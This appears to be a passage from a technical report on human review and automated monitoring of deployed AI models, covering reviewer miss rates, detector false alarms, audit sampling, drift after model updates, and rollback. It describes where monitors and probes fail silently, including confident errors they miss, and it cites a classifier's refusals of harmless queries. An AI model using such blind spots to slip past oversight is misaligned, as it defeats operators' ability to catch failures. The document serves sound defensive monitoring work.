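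The effect of planted errors depends on the feedback reviewers receive. In the driving experiments, participants who were told after every video whether they were right missed 39.7% of hazards at 4% prevalence. The miss rate was 26.6% for a group that received no feedback on individual videos and 25.6% for a group told only about the hazards they had missed. Constant confirmation that nothing was wrong probably taught the first group how rare hazards were. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results support telling reviewers about their misses and not about their correct approvals.

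The effect of feedback may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the increase, because every participant saw the results. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The comparison is small and involves different tasks, but it suggests that one reminder at the start of a long shift isn't enough.

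### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a reviewer is certain that an output is correct or has some doubt. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for probabilities would recover that information. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people decided whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled. A third of all the images had known answers and came with feedback, and blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these.

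With half the feedback images showing blasts, labellers missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, as a lower criterion predicts. With blasts at 20% in the feedback, a group of nine labellers missed about 28% of blasts when they answered yes or no. Averaged probabilities led to far fewer misses. The researchers then corrected the probabilities with

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

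where p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. They fitted α and β to the images with known answers, first for each labeller and then again for the group averages. If α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.56, and an image that the group had doubtfully called normal becomes a blast. After both corrections, the group missed about 9% of blasts, with false alarms at about 3%.

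Correcting only the individual labellers raised their miss rate from 35–40% to about 60%, and the average of nine labellers' corrected answers still missed more than half of the blasts. Epping and colleagues attribute this to the small number of known answers per person, and recommend correcting the group's average instead.

Taking a majority vote among more reviewers doesn't help if they share the same reluctance to flag. When each of three independent reviewers catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.4, the majority catches 35% of errors, compared with 40% for one reviewer. In a laboratory version of the blood-cell task with 10% blasts, individuals missed 51% of the blasts, and the majority of seven missed slightly more. An operator who cares most about misses should therefore investigate whenever any reviewer objects. With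 three independent reviewers at p = 0.4, that rule catches 78% of errors but can produce up to three times as many false alarms as a single reviewer.

The field experiment is a preprint about one kind of image, and its prevalence of 20% is 2,000 times that of the running example. At 1 in 10,000, the correction must also adjust for prevalence. Suppose that in a set where half the items are failures, nine in ten of the outputs that reviewers rate as 90% likely to be failures really are. That rating is then nine times as common among failures as among correct outputs. In ordinary traffic, where the odds of failure are 1 to 9,999, an output with the same rating has only a 0.09% probability of being a failure. The operator should therefore use ratings to choose which outputs to check more closely, and not wait for a corrected probability above 50%.

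This approach requires considerable labelling. If a third of the images have known answers, reviewers make three judgements for every two useful labels. The results above also used nine labels per image.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the model's. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, people's tendency to agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before making their own. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it doesn't estimate how many errors this order would catch. The teachers' incomplete corrections are consistent with anchoring but don't test for it.

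Independent review takes a lot of work because the reviewer has to do the task, not just check it. It is practical for short factual answers and for a few outputs that could do serious harm. In the 2023 version of their radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment properly, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person who sees the AI's prediction.

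In a version that takes less effort, the reviewer writes down the requirements for a correct output before opening it. For the constant-time task, one could be "no comparison may stop at the first difference". This gives the reviewer a specific fault to look for, so a fluent explanation is less likely to mislead them. None of these experiments tests such a checklist, so the operator would have to measure its benefit.

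### A review protocol

Consider the service that answers a million requests a day and fails on 100 of them. Suppose it employs five reviewers, who each check 420 short outputs a day at about a minute each. How many outputs to review, and which ones, depends on the monitoring plan. For whichever outputs reach the reviewers, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Each reviewer starts the day with 20 outputs whose answers are known, half of them failures, and hears about every failure they miss. Splitting these into two blocks of ten would provide a second reminder later in the shift.
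2. For the other 400 outputs, the reviewer reads the request and notes what a correct output needs before seeing the model's answer. The screen doesn't show the model's stated confidence.
3. The reviewer gives a probability that the output is a failure. A specialist checks every output above a cut-off, which the operator sets as low as the specialist's time allows.
4. Four of the 400 outputs are planted failures. Reviewers receive no feedback on these until the end of the week.

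The known and planted outputs take up about 6% of the reviewers' time. A minute is far too short to review code, so the same staff could check only a small fraction as many outputs. As in any test of a detector, the planted failures have to resemble real ones and have confidence above the acceptance threshold. Reviewers will start to recognise the examples unless they are replaced every week.

In a five-day week, the reviewers check 9,900 real outputs. A random sample of that size would contain about one failure, too few to show whether the reviewers catch failures. If the sample came instead from the 1% of outputs that a probe ranks as most suspicious, and that 1% included 13% of all failures, it would contain about 13 failures.

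The catch rate on the hidden planted failures, of which there are 100 a week, is the measurement that can show the protocol failing. The operator sets a minimum rate in advance, for example 60%. If reviewers catch 40 of 100, the exact 95% interval is 30% to 50%, and the protocol has failed. If they catch 70, the interval is 60% to 79%, and its lower end just meets the minimum.

Comparing this rate with the catch rate in the feedback blocks helps to show why reviewers miss failures. If reviewers catch 88% of failures in the blocks and 70% in the main queue, as the radiologists did in their two settings, the likely cause is fatigue or the rarity of errors, and a lower cut-off, shorter shifts or more frequent blocks may help. If they catch only 40% in both, the failures are persuasive even to reviewers who expect them, and reviewers need more time, automated tests or outside sources.

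## Monitoring a model in use

Once a model is in use, the operator has to divide reviewers' time between outputs a detector flags and outputs it doesn't. In the running example, 100 of a million requests a day fail, and the five reviewers can together check 1,980 real outputs a day.

### Alarm volume

Let π be the share of outputs that are failures, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The number of outputs that reviewers must read per failure caught is

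$$\frac{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}{r\pi}$$

If a model produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them are failures, a detector that catches 90% of the failures and flags 1% of the correct outputs raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers would have to check 112 outputs for each failure caught, and checking every flagged output would take about 26 reviewers instead of five.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of outputs to review much faster than it reduces the number of failures caught. The table compares this detector with a probe whose AUROC is 0.80, about the level that probes reached on confident errors. Its figures are based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

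| Correct outputs flagged | False alarms a day | Strong detector: failures caught | Reviews per failure | Probe: failures caught | Reviews per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 98 | 510 | 32 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 112 | 13 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70 | 15 | 2.9 | 350 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 180 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the strong detector raises 1,070 alarms a day, which leaves the reviewers time for 910 other outputs. The rest of this section uses that setting, except in the example of a second check. The setting is optimistic because the strong detector has an AUROC of 0.995, which the guard models described earlier approached only on kinds of failure they had trained on.

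A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can fall sharply between testing and real use just because failures are rarer in use. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, had a 14-billion-parameter model label conversations between programmers as toxic or not, and trained a small classifier to flag labels that were probably wrong. In their test set, about 9% of the labels were wrong, and 68% of the flags were correct. On 124,757 new conversations, roughly 0.24% of the labels were wrong, and 169 of the 1,874 flags (9%) led to a correction. Precision fell even though the classifier flagged a smaller share of correct labels than in the test.

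Small tests also leave the number of false alarms very uncertain. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on six categories of harm. In three of them, the service flagged none of the harmless English examples, but each category had only 115 to 118 such examples, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, a million harmless requests a day would produce 32,000 false alarms a day.

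### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged outputs can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose everything the original detector flags at its 1% setting goes through a second check that also catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of correct outputs. If their errors are independent, 81 failures and about 100 correct outputs remain, or 2.2 reviews per failure caught. However, the second check misses nine failures that the detector caught. If reviewers instead examined everything that either check flagged, they would catch 99 failures, but would need about 200 reviews per failure caught.

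Most of the reduction in reviews disappears if the two checks flag many of the same correct outputs. If the second check also flags half of the correct outputs that the first one flags, about 5,000 of them still need review, and reviewers read 63 outputs for each failure they catch.

Language models used as checks often share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models grading the same items, which makes the panel about as informative as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent graders is less than one. Rahman and colleagues also tried a second language model, flagging the conversations on which it disagreed with the first. Their figures imply that this caught only 4 of the first model's 78 errors. The second model repeated the other 74,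 since there were only two possible labels.

### Auditing unflagged outputs

Reviewing only the alarms gives no information about failures that the detector misses. With the detector at its 0.1% setting, about 999,000 outputs a day go unflagged. If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of 2,000 of these, the 3/n bound still allows as many as about 1,500 missed failures a day. Lowering that limit to 100 a day takes about 30,000 reviews with no failures found. At 910 reviews a day, this takes 33 working days, and the model and its traffic must stay much the same throughout. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the failures they read, the same limit takes about 43,000 reviews.

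A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. If group h contains $N_h$ outputs, and reviewers find $k_h$ failures among the $n_h$ that they read, the estimated number of missed failures is

$$\hat M = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,k_h$$

Each reviewed output represents $N_h/n_h$ outputs in its group. Rahman and colleagues used this method on their 122,883 unflagged conversations. They read 4,800 that the model had called non-toxic and found 4 errors, then read 200 that it had called toxic and found 7. The second group has only about 780 conversations, so each error found there counts for less, and the weighted estimate is 129 missed errors in total. Applying the unweighted rate of 11 errors per 5,000 reviews to all the conversations would have given 270.

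By that estimate, their classifier had caught 57% of the model's errors, compared with 69% in the test. The real share is uncertain because most of the estimate is based on four errors. The 95% interval for the larger group alone is consistent with a share of about 37% to 75%.

Stratifying the audits to oversample suspicious outputs helps to count failures that were nearly flagged, but it weakens the check on the most confident errors, which look normal. Suppose the reviewers spend half of their 910 daily audits on the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged outputs and half on the other 989,000. Each failure found in the suspicious group adds 22 to the day's estimate, and each one found in the large group adds about 2,200. If the reviewers find no failures in five days, the upper bound on failures in the large group is about 1,300 a day. Sampling all the unflagged outputs evenly would have given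 an upper bound of about 660 a day on the total.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use continuous weights instead of groups. Their system at Pinterest measures how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. For outputs that only one user sees, the method reduces to drawing output i with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $s_i^{\gamma}+\varepsilon$, where $s_i$ is a risk score, and estimating the failure rate as

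$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The small constant ε gives every output some chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by number of views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 0.5% violations, γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score, but γ = 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as γ = 1. Degrading the score had a milder effect. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, and the interval widened by 27% to 63%. A weighted audit can therefore still work when its detector gets worse, provided that the sample still contains enough failures.

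Groups and weights can also be combined. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the combination on six classifiers. With 100 labels on a digit-recognition task, its mean squared error was one ninth that of random sampling. The gains were much smaller on several other tasks, and on two of them weights alone sometimes did better. The lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%, 44 times the rate in the running example.

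### Estimates from the overlap of two detectors

Two detectors offer what looks like a cheaper estimate. If they flag failures independently, the size of their overlap shows how many both have missed, as it does for two graders. Chapman's version of the formula also works when the overlap is zero:

$$\hat N = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1}-1$$

Here a and b are the numbers of confirmed failures that each detector found, and m is the number that both found. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the formula to two ways of searching for a type of betting market. One found 49 markets, the other found 56, and both found 30 of the same ones, which gives an estimated total of 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104.

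The estimate is too low if both detectors miss the same kinds of failure. Suppose neither can detect 40 of the day's 100 failures. Of the other 60, one finds 48, the other finds 45, and 36 are found by both. The formula estimates 60 failures in total, with an interval of 56 to 64. The interval measures only random variation, so it does not account for the 40 that neither can detect.

Replacing one detector with a random sample solves the problem. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, study this design for counting cases of disease. Random selection can't depend on what the detector sees, so the two sources are independent however biased the detector is. In its simplest form, the estimate is

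$$\hat N = \text{failures found by the detector} + \frac{\text{failures found only by the sample}}{\psi}$$

where ψ is the share of all outputs in the random sample. But when ψ is 0.002, the sample will usually contain no missed failures, and the estimate will equal the detector's own count. The operator still needs an upper bound from the clean reviews. An overlap estimate from two detectors is useful mainly as a warning, since a result far above the number already found means that many failures are getting through.

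### When the model changes

Updating a language model can break a detector that relies on it without obvious signs of failure. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while its average confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. An operator who tracked only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

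The experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but not that ordinary updates break classifiers. The researchers describe the noise as turning an embedding by about 1°, but by their own formula, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions turns it by about 31°. They report a similar collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because that should barely change the order of the scores. They also conclude that fine-tuned models are harder to monitor, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one of 4 billion, so size could account for the difference.

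The evidence from a real upgrade is one company's unreplicated report on its own system. *Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, 2025), a post from the company Variance, describes how a confidence signal that an operator relies on can stop working after a model upgrade. In a May 2025 discussion of the post, its author suggested that the newer model's training had damaged its calibration, but called this "more of a hunch" and wondered whether others could reproduce the effect.

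A detector can also fail because the traffic changes. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for detecting requests that could help a cyberattack did not generalize to long inputs when they were trained on short ones.

Ordinary software monitoring will not reveal these problems, because it checks only whether a system responds and how fast. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent, and recommends also tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. Averages of these measures can reveal a broad change, but one failure in 10,000 hardly affects them.

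Operators who use a model through an API may not know that it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap test that requests a single token and compares its average log-probability over time. The test works only if the provider returns token probabilities.

After any change of model, the operator should repeat these checks:

- **Acceptance threshold.** Run both versions on the same requests with known answers, and compare coverage and the error rate among accepted answers.
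- **False alarms.** Run the detector on 10,000 new outputs. Only about one will be a failure, so nearly every alarm is false and no one has to label the set first. Thirty alarms instead of the expected ten would mean that the queue is about to triple.
- **Recall.** Score known failures with the new model and keep those that it would accept. A probe needs new training, because it reads activations that the update has changed.
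- **Past failures.** Run every prompt that has caused a failure again, many times each.
- **Audits.** Start counting clean reviews from zero, since those of the old version don't bound the failure rate of the new one.

Models that label or grade outputs need monitoring too. Pinterest uses a fixed version of its labelling model where possible and tests every new version on examples labelled by experts.

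Sending 1% of traffic to the new version first is a sensible precaution, but if that is 10,000 requests a day, only one failure a day is expected. A trial of a few days can expose a broken threshold, but it would include too few failures to show that the failure rate has stayed the same.

### Published figures from production

Model developers have published fuller figures on automatic screening than on human review. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects several. Anthropic's classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In the running example, that would be about 500 wrongly refused requests a day. An earlier version had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company and acknowledges that this takes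 significant computing power.

*Exstill* takes these numbers from the companies' own publications. The numbers don't include how many alarms people review or how many failures pass unnoticed, so an operator can't use them to plan staffing. A refusal rate also doesn't measure the size of a review queue, because nobody has to read a request the system blocks automatically.

Figures on review effort are available from other settings. Rahman and colleagues spent about 16 hours reviewing their 1,874 flagged conversations, or about half a minute each. Pinterest samples 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. A language model labels them, and people check a random subset.

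Pinterest also alerts an employee when a weekly rate changes by more than its sample can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5%. The running example can't match this. If reviewers count K failures a week, the smallest relative change that they would detect 80% of the time is, by Dobi and colleagues' formula,

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

Confirming 70 failures a day for five days gives K = 350, enough to detect a change of about 21%. Even a perfect review of all 700 failures in a seven-day week would detect only changes of 15% or more. A fall in the count could mean that the model has improved or that the detector has stopped working. Planting failures can distinguish the two cases, because a working detector should still flag them at the usual rate.

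### When to search, roll back or retrain

The response to a failure should depend on where it appeared. The detector misses about 30 failures a day at the chosen setting, so a random audit of 910 unflagged outputs should find one roughly every 37 working days. The thresholds below follow from this arithmetic, but no experiment has tested them as a policy. An operator facing severe harms should act sooner.

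| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A failure of a known kind among the alarms | Count it and watch the weekly total |
| A failure of a new kind, or any failure in the random audit | Search for others like it |
| Two failures in the random audit within a week | Assume that the detector misses more than expected; test its recall and enlarge the audit |
| Irreversible harm, or clear evidence that an update raised the failure rate | Block the affected function or return to the earlier version |
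| A repeated failure that the earlier version also produces | Retrain, and restrict the function until the new version passes |

Two failures in a week justify a stronger response because that would happen in fewer than 1% of weeks if the detector worked as expected. An expert should confirm that the failures are real before anyone acts on them. When an alert fires at Pinterest, the system relabels the same sample and sends the items that most influence the estimate to specialists.

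The operator can start a search by running the failed request again, perhaps 100 times. If it fails nearly every time, the input is the cause, and the operator should look through the logs for similar requests. If there are 1,000 of these a day, reading 300 of their outputs without finding a failure puts an upper bound of about 10 a day on failures of this kind, a far tighter bound than reading 300 outputs from random traffic could give. If the failure doesn't recur in 100 runs, it is probably rare across samples, and the operator will need amplification to measure it.

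Returning to an earlier version makes sense only if that version fails less often. To check, the operator can run the affected prompts 1,000 times on each version. If the old version fails 3 times and the new one 15 times, the new one is almost certainly worse, because versions with equal failure rates would split the failures at least this unevenly in the same direction only 0.4% of the time. An operator who restores the old version should also restore its thresholds and detector.

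Restoring an earlier version of a model also doesn't undo what the model has already done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These results concern agents within a single task, not model versions, but restoring an older model likewise doesn't reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

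Retraining on the failures that reviewers confirmed can make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a detector catches 70 failures a day and misses 30, and retraining removes 90% of the failures it catches and none of those it misses. The total falls from 100 a day to 37, but the detector catches only 7 of those, so its detection rate falls from 70% to 19%. The operator should therefore judge the retrained model by new random audits and by its performance on kinds of failure kept out of the training data, as well as by the number of alarms.
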